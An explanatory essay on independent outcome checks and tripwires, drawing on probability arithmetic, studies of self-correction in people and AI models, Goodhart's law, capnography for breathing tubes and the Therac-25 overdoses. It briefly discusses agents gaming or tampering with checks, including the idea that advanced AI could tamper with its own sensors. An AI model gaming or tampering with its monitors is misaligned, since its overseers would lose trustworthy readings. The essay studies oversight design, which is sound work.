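# Outcome checks and tripwires that do not rely on an agent's own reasoning

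## What it means to check the outcome directly

A surgeon halfway through an operation can give reasons to believe it is going well: the anatomy looked normal, each step followed the plan, and blood loss is about as expected. But an anaesthetist can feel the patient's neck for a pulse, and if there is none, it no longer matters how good the surgeon's reasons are.

The finger on the neck is an outcome check, a test that measures the state of the thing people want to protect without using the plan, reasons or report of the agent working on it. An agent here is anyone or anything that acts, such as a surgeon, a pilot, a trading firm or a computer program. Outcome checks exist because agents can be wrong about what their actions do, and the same mistake can keep them from noticing. Engineers have built these checks into factory machines, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and more recently into the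 software around AI systems. Most are far simpler than the agents they monitor.

### Terms

An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout, whatever the agent does, such as that the patient has a pulse, the aircraft is above the ground, or the customer records exist. A tripwire is an outcome check that triggers a fixed response, usually a stop, when its condition fails. A circuit breaker is a tripwire that temporarily halts a whole process.

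An interlock makes a dangerous action physically impossible unless a condition holds. The Fabricator's *Interlocks as machine safety devices* gives household examples, such as a car that starts only in Park and a washing machine whose door will not open while the drum spins. Many engineers use the word more loosely. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, applies it to any device that keeps an installed system safe without the operator's intervention, which includes tripwires. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, a trade reference, distinguishes a trip, which detects a departure from safe limits and restores a safe state, from an interlock, which prevents the step that would cause the departure. An interlock releases by itself once its condition holds again, but a trip should normally stay tripped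 until someone resets it.

Outcome checks differ from rules about which actions an agent may take. A rule might say "Never delete a table in the live database", whereas an outcome check would count the records. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions* discusses rules against things an agent should not do even when they seem right to it. Like a tripwire, such a rule holds even when the agent is convinced it should be broken, and it has the advantage of applying before any harm begins. But someone has to foresee the dangerous action and write the rule, and the agent usually has to recognise that the rule covers what it is about to do. A program that overwrote every row would not break the rule against deleting the table, but a count of intact records would still fall to zero.

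### The trouble with checking one's own reasoning

Suppose an engineer argues that an action has a one in a million chance of causing harm. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, a figure like this is conditional: it is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. Write X for the harm and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

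If the engineer's argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and harm follows one time in a hundred when it does, the total chance of harm is about 11 in a million, eleven times the engineer's figure. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a million. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the engineer has made a mistake.

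One in a thousand is a fair guess at how often a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they look first at an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. An influential safety analysis put the chance of the older machine producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would already give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers could only ever find themselves on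 a planet that had survived. The American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, so the conclusion held, but the original argument was weaker than everyone had thought. Some estimates are far lower than any human argument could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

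When an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Doubt could just as well lower the estimate if the argument gives a middling probability, but then the correction hardly matters.

The agent could respond by going over the argument again, which lowers P(not A) in the formula. An outcome check instead lowers the chance of harm given that the argument is flawed, and no one has to find the flaw. If a check stops nine in ten harms, whatever their cause, the total falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. To get the same result from review alone, the engineer would have to find 99 of every 100 flaws.

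People are not that good at reviewing their own arguments, though they can be more critical of the same arguments when they think someone else wrote them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had volunteers solve five logic problems and write down their reasons, then judge answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people. For one problem they swapped the labels, so that participants saw their own argument as a stranger's and a different answer as their own. Among those who missed the swap, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier (58% in a second experiment). They were fairly discerning, rejecting 66% of their invalid arguments and 41% of their valid ones in the first experiment.

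Evidence from medicine is more mixed. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) asked students to diagnose written cases, list evidence for and against their first idea, consider alternatives and then decide. The students changed their diagnosis in 17% of cases. Thirty of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one and 40 did the reverse. However, *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that rank structured reflection among the more successful ways to improve diagnosis, and Lambe and colleagues note that earlier studies found a benefit, particularly for complex cases. Reflection probably helps some doctors some of the time, but it cannot supply a fact that the case notes leave out.

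AI models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can hold everything fixed except who made the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes either in a user's message or in a model's own earlier output. Across 14 open models, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" removed 89% of that gap, which suggests that much of it is habit. Models trained to reason at length have less of this habit. Tsui also tested errors that models had made unprompted and failed to correct. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and treating an error as someone else's would not supply that knowledge.

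*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a second opinion with a measurement. Six small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, judged their own answers about medical images and on average accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model judging it had also produced it. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, since 79% of the time it reached the original error or something compatible with it. It worked better to find one concrete visual fact on which the answer depended, have the model record that fact without seeing the answer, and use the record to accept or reject the answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that had been accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. One likely reason the gain was modest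 is that the same model was still examining the image.

### Independence

Independence is the degree to which a check's errors are unrelated to the errors of the agent it watches. It matters as much as accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two judges who accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

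rate at which both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong together 0.5% of the time. If the less accurate judge also makes every mistake the better one makes, both are wrong 5% of the time, ten times as often, even though their individual error rates are the same. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the outputs of language models, both are wrong roughly 2.1% of the time.

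Adding a different reasoner provides less independence than one might hope. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between internal measures of what the models represented as true fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models, so better checkers may not solve the problem. Knight and Leveson (1986) found a similar pattern in conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they had 27 versions of a program written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Reasoners that start from the same information tend to make the same mistakes, so a sensor that measures something else is more likely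 to fail in different cases.

### The price of false trips

Checks also make errors. A false trip is when a check fires but nothing is wrong, and a miss is when the outcome is going wrong but the check doesn't fire.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, 10 would do harm. The agent's own review catches 3 of the 10. An independent check catches 9, but it also stops 1% of the harmless actions, or about 100. Only 9 of its roughly 109 stops are justified, so the people who work with the check will see it as wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

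The check may still be worth having. It prevents 9 harms and causes 109 stops, so if all harms are equally bad and all stops are equally bad, it is worthwhile only when a harm is more than about 12 times as bad as a stop. A death is easily that much worse than a minute's delay, but one spoiled batch may not be that much worse than halting a production line.

The check is harder to justify if the agent's review stays in place or if harmful actions are rarer. If the review would have made 3 of the check's 9 catches anyway, the check adds only 6 catches for about 106 extra stops, so a harm has to be nearly 18 times as bad as a stop to justify it. Rarity has a larger effect, since with the same check and 1 harmful action in 10,000, a harm has to be about 112 times as bad as a stop. The rarer the harm, the lower the false-trip rate has to be for people to accept the check.

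### Directness against time

The most direct check on a surgical operation is whether the patient has died. This check is very hard to fool, but it comes too late to be useful. That conflict between reliability and timing is the central problem in designing outcome checks. In practice, designers choose a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about and changes earlier. Blood oxygen falls before the heart stops, and exhaled carbon dioxide, which anaesthetists use to confirm the position of a breathing tube, gives warning sooner still.

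A check is early enough if the time it takes to detect a fault, plus the time the response takes to work, is less than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. If the harm becomes irreversible five minutes after the fault and the response takes two minutes, the check has less than three minutes to detect the fault. Where people can reverse the harm, for instance by restoring records from a backup, the deadline is later and the check can measure the outcome itself.

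The US Code of Federal Regulations requires that, for reactor variables with a safety limit, automatic protection be set to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds the limit. The trip point, at which the protection activates, is therefore some distance inside the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also considered "anticipatory" trips, which act even earlier. It noted that they reduce the upset to the plant and, in principle, the number of times the emergency systems have to work.

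A check becomes less reliable with each step back from the outcome towards its cause. An early proxy can change for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which produces false alarms. The outcome can also fail without affecting the proxy, in which case the check misses the failure.

### Five questions to ask of a check

1. What does it read? The useful answer names the proxy and also the ways in which the outcome could be lost while the proxy looks normal. A heart monitor reads electrical activity, and a heart can keep up an electrical rhythm for a while without pumping blood.

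2. Who controls the sensor? If the agent supplies the reading, the check is only another report from the agent. The UK safety regulator's guidance, HSE's *Control systems*, wants ordinary control systems kept separate from the safety system when their failure would put extra demands on it. Separation does not make the sensor reliable, however. NIOSH describes a factory press that should have moved only when two operators each pressed a button. A switch with a broken case set it off while one worker's hand was under the ram.

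3. When does it fire, and does that leave time for the response to work?

4. What happens next, and who can override it? An override is the power of the agent or an operator to carry on after the check has fired. Some overrides are deliberate: NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings* lists the permitted bypasses of a reactor's trip system alongside the trip settings. Others come about because the check is a nuisance. In another of NIOSH's cases, a bottle-trimming machine had clear plastic doors that shut it off when anyone opened them. A manager had the doors removed so that operators could reach jammed bottles more easily, and the machine later injured a worker's hand.

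5. Does the party under the check gain by passing it? A pulse does not try to look healthy. A hospital, a trader or a program in training may have a good deal riding on the reading.

### When passing becomes the aim

The fifth question matters because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises for the proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

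Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest readings also favors errors that raise the reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be good on average, but less good than their height suggests. Only measuring the goal itself avoids this problem entirely.

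Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind becomes too strong for the instrument, which then reads low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

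Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the proxy changes the system that linked the proxy to the goal. For example, a planner might build so many windmills where the wind is strongest that they slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

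The damage from optimising a proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the effect is weak, and a higher proxy value still implies a better expected outcome. If very large discrepancies are common enough that their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, the relationship turns negative at the highest proxy values, and pushing the proxy higher makes the expected outcome worse.

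The adversarial kind is usually the most serious for a check. Gaming means satisfying the check without delivering the outcome it stands for, as when a surgical unit judged on its survival rate turns away the sickest patients. Tampering is gaming that changes the sensor or its reading and leaves the thing measured alone. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results can tamper by altering the exam papers. In discussing tripwires for advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has to account for machines that could tamper with their own sensors. Choosing a better proxy does not help against tampering, because even a perfectly chosen measure is useless once the agent can set its recorded value.

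## Exhaled carbon dioxide as the check on a breathing tube

Patients who cannot breathe for themselves often need a tube in the windpipe so that a machine can push oxygen into their lungs. To insert the tube, which is called intubation, a clinician lifts the tongue with a lighted blade called a laryngoscope, looks for the vocal cords and slides the tube between them. The tube can instead enter the oesophagus, which lies just behind the windpipe, and the machine then inflates the stomach. Most patients have also had a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they cannot breathe on their own. If nobody notices the misplaced tube, they suffer brain damage or die within minutes.

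Clinicians make this mistake often and usually correct it straight away. *Intubation Practices and Adverse Peri-intubation Events in Critically Ill Patients* (Russotto, Myatra and colleagues, 2021) reports the INTUBE study, which followed 2,964 emergency intubations in 29 countries. The tube entered the oesophagus in 167 of them, about 1 in 18. The rate is lower in planned surgery. *Time to retire 'No trace wrong place'* (Cook, 2025) gives rates of about 3% with an ordinary laryngoscope and 1% with a videolaryngoscope, which carries a camera, from randomised trials held mostly in operating theatres.

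Failure to recognise a misplaced breathing tube is rare but deadly. NAP4, a UK-wide audit of airway complications, received nine reports of this. Six of the patients died and one suffered brain damage. The main guideline, *Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022), comes from an international group, the Project for Universal Management of Airways (PUMA). It uses the NAP4 data to estimate that severe harm occurs in about 1 in 10,000 intubations in emergency departments, 1 in 15,000 in intensive care and 1 in a million during anaesthesia, but warns that these figures are very uncertain.

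A later audit, NAP7, received six reports of such cases, all during anaesthesia, and four of the patients had a cardiac arrest. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Sustained Exhaled CO2* treats this as evidence that the profession is not making progress on the problem, since by its count only four of the NAP4 cases happened during anaesthesia (Chrimes and colleagues count three). The comparison is weak because NAP7 audited cardiac arrests around surgery, not airway problems. But no organisation collects these cases systematically, so there are no better figures on the trend.

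### Why the operator's own checks mislead

A tube placed in the oesophagus can seem to be in the windpipe, because the chest may rise, mist may form inside the tube, and a stethoscope may pick up apparent breath sounds. Cook reports that misting occurs with about 70% of tubes in the oesophagus, and that listeners in trials heard breath sounds with 14% to 18% of them. In the cases that Chrimes and colleagues reviewed, someone reported breath sounds every time anyone listened to the lungs. Reassuring signs were to be expected there, since the team had missed the error in every case, but the review still shows how little protection a stethoscope gives in such cases.

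The operator's memory of seeing the tube pass between the vocal cords can also be wrong. A forceful push with the laryngoscope stretches the opening of the oesophagus and turns its edges white, so that they look like vocal cords. Chrimes and colleagues call this "glottic impersonation". It is more likely when the operator is in a hurry, has a poor view and expects to see the larynx. Even if the memory is right, the tube may have moved since.

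A second look by the person who placed the tube has little independence from the first, so looking again helps much more if someone else does it. In the cases reviewed for the guideline, the person who had placed the tube never found the error by looking again, but a different operator often did.

Chrimes and colleagues name three biases that keep clinicians from correcting the error. Confirmation bias leads them to rely on breath sounds even though the carbon dioxide trace is flat and the patient's oxygen level is falling. Anchoring keeps them fixated on one explanation, such as severe airway spasm. Omission bias makes clinicians more reluctant to cause harm by acting than by doing nothing, so they leave in a tube they are unsure about.

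Experience does not prevent this and may make it worse. Carbon dioxide readings go missing for many reasons, such as a disconnected sampling line, and an anaesthetist who has always found a harmless cause learns to expect one. Chrimes and colleagues think the most experienced operators may therefore be especially reluctant to accept that the tube is in the oesophagus. These operators are also the hardest to challenge. Junior staff defer to them, and a fellow consultant who arrives to help may keep quiet to avoid seeming disrespectful.

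### What the capnograph reads

A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas coming back through the breathing tube and plots it on a screen, breath by breath. The body produces carbon dioxide continuously, the blood carries it to the lungs, and the lungs exhale it. The stomach normally contains very little, so a steady trace shows that gas is moving in and out of the lungs and that blood is flowing through them. The trace is a close proxy for oxygen reaching the brain, and the operator's opinion about the tube does not affect it.

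The carbon dioxide check is also quick. *Confirmatory methods for endotracheal tube placement in out-of-hospital settings* cites a study in which getting a reading at the seventh breath took a mean of 21 seconds. That leaves time to replace the tube before most patients come to harm.

Chrimes and colleagues set four criteria for what they call "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide". A trace has to meet all of them.

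1. The level rises when the patient breathes out and falls when they breathe in. Fresh gas from the machine contains almost no carbon dioxide, so the reading should drop with each breath in. The timing also distinguishes the trace from the airway pressure curve, which many monitors show on the same screen and which rises as the machine pushes a breath in. Carbon dioxide in the stomach can imitate the right pattern for a while, because some of the gas that the machine pushes down comes back up.

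2. The peaks stay level or grow over at least seven breaths. Carbon dioxide can get into the stomach from fizzy drinks, from antacids, or from the gas that doctors use to inflate the stomach for an endoscopy. Rescue breaths from a bystander can put exhaled air there, and so can long ventilation through a face mask. But nothing replenishes the supply, so the peaks shrink. If the first peak were 5 kPa, about the normal level, and each breath washed out a fifth of the gas, the seventh peak would be 1.3 kPa. A glance at the screen would still find a trace, but not a sustained one. This criterion can fail to catch a misplaced tube if some gas is reaching the lungs by an unusual route. One such route is a fistula, an abnormal passage between the windpipe and the oesophagus. Another arises in children, when a tube without an inflatable cuff sits high in the oesophagus and gas leaks around it.

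3. The peaks are more than 1 kPa (7.5 mmHg) above the baseline. If the patient's heart is beating, a properly placed tube is very unlikely to give less than this. Gas from the stomach can exceed the threshold for the first few breaths, so height alone is not enough. The criterion can also fail a tube that is in the right place, since little blood reaches the lungs in a cardiac arrest. Chrimes and colleagues advise the team to check for a heartbeat and start good chest compressions if there is none. If the reading then stays below 1 kPa, they should treat the trace as having failed.

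4. The reading makes sense for this patient. This is there for the fistula and the child's uncuffed tube, which can satisfy the other three. It is the only criterion that depends much on clinical judgement, which is a concern when judgement is what tends to go wrong. However, because a trace has to meet all four, judgement can only reject a trace that has passed the others. It cannot rescue one that has failed.

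A trace that passes the check shows that the tube is not in the oesophagus at that moment. The tube could still be too low, in the airway to one lung, or too high, above the vocal cords. It can also slip out later, particularly in children or during chest compressions, so the guideline calls for continuous monitoring while the tube is in.

Some hospitals and ambulances use a cheaper device, a paper indicator that changes colour in the presence of carbon dioxide. It detects the gas but doesn't show the shape of the trace. *Esophageal Intubation of an Infant* (Anderson, Sunga and Sadosty, 2015) describes a 68-day-old baby whose indicator turned from purple to yellow, as it would with a correctly placed tube. The staff heard breath sounds on both sides and saw condensation in the tube, and the baby's oxygen level was stable, but a chest X-ray showed signs that the tube was in the oesophagus.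 A US trial comparing the two devices in 2,092 critically ill adults was still recruiting in May 2026, according to Decentrialz's *Waveform Capnography Compared to Colorimetric Carbon Dioxide Detection During Tracheal Intubation*.

### Why a normal oxygen level proves little

The baby's stable oxygen level points to a wider problem with relying on the pulse oximeter, the clip that every patient under anaesthesia wears to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A misplaced tube does its damage by causing low oxygen, but the oximeter's reading changes too late to serve as a second check on the tube.

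Before intubation, staff give the patient pure oxygen to fill the lungs with a reserve. Russotto and Sorbello (2025), in *Airway management in critically ill patients*, put the resting lung volume of a healthy adult sitting up at 30 to 35 ml per kilogram and the oxygen consumption of a paralysed adult at about 230 ml a minute. At 70 kg, that is at least 2.1 litres of oxygen, in theory enough for nine minutes. The oximeter reading drops before the reserve runs out, and much sooner in someone with damaged lungs. But it can still look perfect for the first minute or more with the tube in the oesophagus, and better preparation prolongs this false reassurance.

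Patients who are still partly breathing on their own can also maintain their oxygen levels for a time, because air gets into the lungs around the misplaced tube. They then deteriorate suddenly after receiving a muscle relaxant.

Chrimes and colleagues therefore treat a falling oximeter reading as a further reason to remove the tube, but say that a normal reading should not influence the decision when the carbon dioxide trace has failed.

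### Removing the tube by default

A capnograph becomes part of a tripwire only if the team has a fixed response to a failed reading. The PUMA guideline's central recommendation is that the team should remove the tube if the trace does not meet the four criteria and there is no obvious fault they can fix at once, such as a disconnected sensor. They then give oxygen through a face mask or a supraglottic airway, a device that sits above the vocal cords. This applies even when the intubation seemed easy and the operator is sure the tube is in the right place.

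Chrimes and colleagues would have the team remove the tube when the risk that it is in the oesophagus is unacceptable, even without proof, and accept that clinicians will remove some well-placed tubes as a result. They argue that leaving a tube in the oesophagus is catastrophic, whereas removing a well-placed one usually means a minute or two of ventilation by mask and another attempt. Also, many of the faults that stop carbon dioxide from coming back through a well-placed tube, such as a plug of blood or mucus, stop oxygen from getting in, so the patient loses little when a blocked tube is removed.

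*Detecting cervical esophagus with ultrasound on healthy voluntaries* cites studies in emergency medicine in which capnography correctly identified 93% of well-placed tubes and 97% of misplaced ones. As a rough estimate, 1,000 emergency intubations at the INTUBE rate would put 56 tubes in the oesophagus. Capnography would flag 54 of them, along with 66 well-placed tubes, so over half of the tubes removed would have been in the right place. That is a high proportion, but 66 repeat attempts are worth accepting if they prevent even a few deaths. The stethoscope, which identified 83% of misplaced tubes in the same studies, would miss nine or ten of the 56. Some smaller studies found that capnography made no errors. None of these figures comes from a test of the four PUMA criteria.

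The check sometimes trips when the tube is in the right place. *Analysis of tracheal intubation in out-of-hospital helicopter emergency medicine* describes a helicopter crew trying to resuscitate a newborn. Video showed the tube in the windpipe, but the crew could not get a carbon dioxide trace, so they removed the tube and ventilated by mask. In the same set of recordings, three other tubes were in the oesophagus, and the crews realised this only when they checked for carbon dioxide or listened to the chest.

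One objection to removing the tube is that repeated attempts are themselves dangerous. In the INTUBE study, 43.2% of patients whose first intubation attempt succeeded had a major complication, such as a collapse in blood pressure, compared with 51.5% of those who needed two attempts. Part of that difference probably arises because patients who are hard to intubate tend to be sicker or to have more difficult anatomy. Chrimes and colleagues accept that repeat attempts carry some risk but still favour removal on balance.

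They do allow an exception when the operator has a reasonable basis for believing that the tube is in the windpipe and removing it is likely to cause serious harm, for example because the patient would be hard to ventilate by mask. The operator should then tell the team both reasons, call for help and test the tube's position in another way. The first check is a fresh look with a laryngoscope, preferably by someone else. Other options are a flexible camera passed down the tube, ultrasound, and a suction bulb that refills if the tube is in the rigid windpipe but not if it is in the soft oesophagus.

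This exception is narrower than it sounds, because a good explanation for the missing carbon dioxide is not enough to keep the tube in. The team must remove the tube if they cannot rule out that it is in the oesophagus, cannot restore the trace, or see the oxygen level drop while they are trying. They must do so even if a camera has shown the tube in the windpipe, since it may have a blockage that the camera does not show. After removing it, the team checks for carbon dioxide again through the mask. If carbon dioxide appears, the tube was the problem. It stays absent while air is clearly moving only in rare cases, such as a massive clot in the lungs. The team can then leave a new tube in place once they have confirmed its position by other means.

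### Why "no trace = wrong place" was not enough

The four criteria replaced a much simpler rule. In 2018, after coroners' reports on two deaths, the Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Difficult Airway Society began promoting the slogan "no trace = wrong place". During a cardiac arrest, chest compressions push enough blood through the lungs to produce some exhaled carbon dioxide, so a flat trace during good compressions suggests a problem with the tube, though many clinicians believed it was normal.

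The slogan was easy to remember and correct about flat traces. But many patients with a tube in the oesophagus have a trace that is faint, misshapen or fading. Clinicians could put a poor trace down to cardiac arrest or bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and the slogan gave them no reason to stop. Cook also found people wrongly inferring from it that any trace meant the tube was in the right place. A missing trace does not always mean a misplaced tube, as others objected, but this matters less than it seems to, because a patient with a blocked tube is not getting oxygen either.

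Chrimes and colleagues found only anecdotal reports of bronchospasm abolishing the carbon dioxide trace, and consider it extremely unlikely to do so if the ventilator uses enough pressure and allows time to breathe out. Bronchospasm was still a particularly tempting explanation for a missing trace. They advise the team to adjust the ventilator accordingly and, if the trace still doesn't appear, to stop attributing its absence to bronchospasm.

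Cook, who wrote the original campaign and co-wrote the PUMA guideline, argued in March 2025 for dropping the slogan. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Patient safety* page now lists it as retired. The new criteria are longer than the slogan, but a flat trace still fails them.

### Absent, unread or overruled

Patients have continued to die, often with no capnograph in use, and in most of the documented cases a false reading was not involved. Russotto and colleagues report that in the INTUBE study clinicians did not use capnography for 115 of the 167 patients (68.9%) whose tube entered the oesophagus. (Russotto and Sorbello's 2025 review mistakenly gives this as the share in which capnography was used.) Across all patients, 34.5% had waveform capnography during intubation, and in general wards only 6.9% did. The most common first check, in 57.9% of cases, was listening to the chest. The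 study could not attribute any deaths to the lack of capnography, but it began more than seven years after NAP4 had drawn attention to the same problem.

A capnograph helps only if the team acts on its readings. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation* summarises the death of Glenda Logsdail, a healthy 61-year-old who needed an emergency appendix operation in August 2020. Her airway was not difficult, but a consultant anaesthetist put the tube in her oesophagus. The capnograph was running the whole time. Three minutes later she was profoundly short of oxygen, and the consultant concluded that she was having a severe allergic reaction and treated her for that. Her heart stopped. Nobody recognised the error until eleven minutes after the cardiac arrest call, by which time a second consultant had arrived. She died five days later.

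The coroner found that one anaesthetist had mistaken the airway pressure curve for the carbon dioxide trace, and that the team's hierarchy had stopped others from speaking up. Chartable's *Why does oesophageal intubation still go unrecognised?*, a podcast listing that appears to concern the same death, describes an apparent failure to check the capnograph at all. Either way, a reliable check was available, but a confident expert kept acting on a different diagnosis. Chrimes and colleagues report other cases in which operators refused to let a colleague replace the tube or even check its position, despite several clear signs that it was in the oesophagus.

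The death of Joseph Parker, aged 18, shows how a brief look at the monitor can do harm. According to the coroner's report *Joseph Parker* (Voisin, 2024), two doctors intubated him in February 2022 using a videolaryngoscope. Both said they had watched the guide for the tube enter his windpipe. They recalled seeing two or three breaths of carbon dioxide, and the chest movement, breath sounds and fogging all seemed to confirm that the tube was in place. Then large amounts of vomit came up, his oxygen level dropped and, about four minutes after they had begun, his heart stopped. A third doctor arrived, noticed that there was no carbon dioxide trace, looked with a laryngoscope and replaced the tube. His heart restarted, but he had suffered a fatal brain injury.

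An expert witness thought it unlikely that there had ever been a recognisable trace. *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation (again)*, by the UK anaesthesia safety group SALG, discusses what is evidently the same case and suggests that the tube, which nobody had tied in place, may have started in the windpipe and slipped out. The PUMA criteria would address both possibilities, because they require seven breaths rather than two or three and the team has to keep watching afterwards. But the guideline came out some months after the intubation, and Voisin noted that no standard guidance at the time specified what the trace should look like.

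The best evidence that the check can fail comes from cardiac arrests. Maissan, van Lieshout and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of video laryngoscopy on the first-pass success rate*, studied patients in the Netherlands whom ambulance nurses had intubated before a helicopter team arrived. The helicopter doctors found 42 of 246 tubes (17.1%) in the oesophagus, although the ambulance crews had measured carbon dioxide. Of those 42 patients, 39 were in cardiac arrest. Maissan and colleagues suggest that the measurement is less informative in cardiac arrest because the readings are low. The nurses may also have seen no carbon dioxide and blamed the arrest, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because these patients needed a helicopter, the rate in ordinary ambulance work may well be lower.

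Coroners in England can write to organisations they believe could prevent further deaths. In a letter of July 2024, Voisin noted that other coroners had already written about misplaced tubes, apparently without effect, and that NHS England no longer classed the error as a "Never Event", its term for serious incidents that should not happen. The professional bodies replied that they supported the PUMA guideline and would publicise it. The Royal College of Anaesthetists now offers five-minute team exercises on the subject, and SALG has issued advice on where the carbon dioxide trace should appear on the screen and how it should look.

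Other proposals aim to make the reading harder to ignore. Chrimes and colleagues want the operator and the assistant each to check the trace and say aloud whether it is sustained, in words that invite the other to disagree. They also want manufacturers to shade in the carbon dioxide curve so that nobody confuses it with the pressure curve. Finally, they suggest exploring monitors that combine the gas, pressure and oxygen readings and play a spoken message that the team must rule out a tube in the oesophagus.

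## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had no check nearly as good as the working capnograph connected to Glenda Logsdail when she died. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced safety devices used in an earlier model with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died from the effects.

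There was no official investigation of the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, depositions and regulators' files, but could not get details of how AECL had developed the software.

### Two beams from one machine

A medical accelerator produces a beam of fast electrons, which can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 offered both treatments, using a turntable to rotate the equipment for each into the beam.

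*Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, describes the turntable's three positions. For electron treatment, the turntable carried magnets that spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For X-ray treatment, it carried the target and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener, which makes the X-ray field uniform. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that the electron current has to be about 100 times greater than in electron treatment. The third position, used with the beam off, held a mirror for lining up the patient with an ordinary light.

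If the machine produces the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong place, a concentrated electron beam about 100 times stronger than it should be reaches the patient. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. Several of the overdoses probably exceeded 10,000 rads, though to a small part of the body.

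The invariant is therefore that the high current flows only when the target and flattener are in the beam. The earlier Therac-20, which AECL had built with the French company CGR, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. The Therac-20 was based on an older machine that hospitals had used without a computer, and its computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The same computer moved the turntable and checked its position.

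### Tyler, Texas, 1986

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour from his back. He was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. The operator left him face down on the table, went to the console outside the shielded room and typed the prescription. She entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to move through the remaining fields, which were correct. The screen showed that the settings matched and the beam was ready, so she pressed "B" to turn it on.

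The machine stopped almost at once. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. A sheet attached to the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later said this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The machine classed the problem as minor, so she could resume by pressing "P" for proceed. She did, and it stopped again with the same message.

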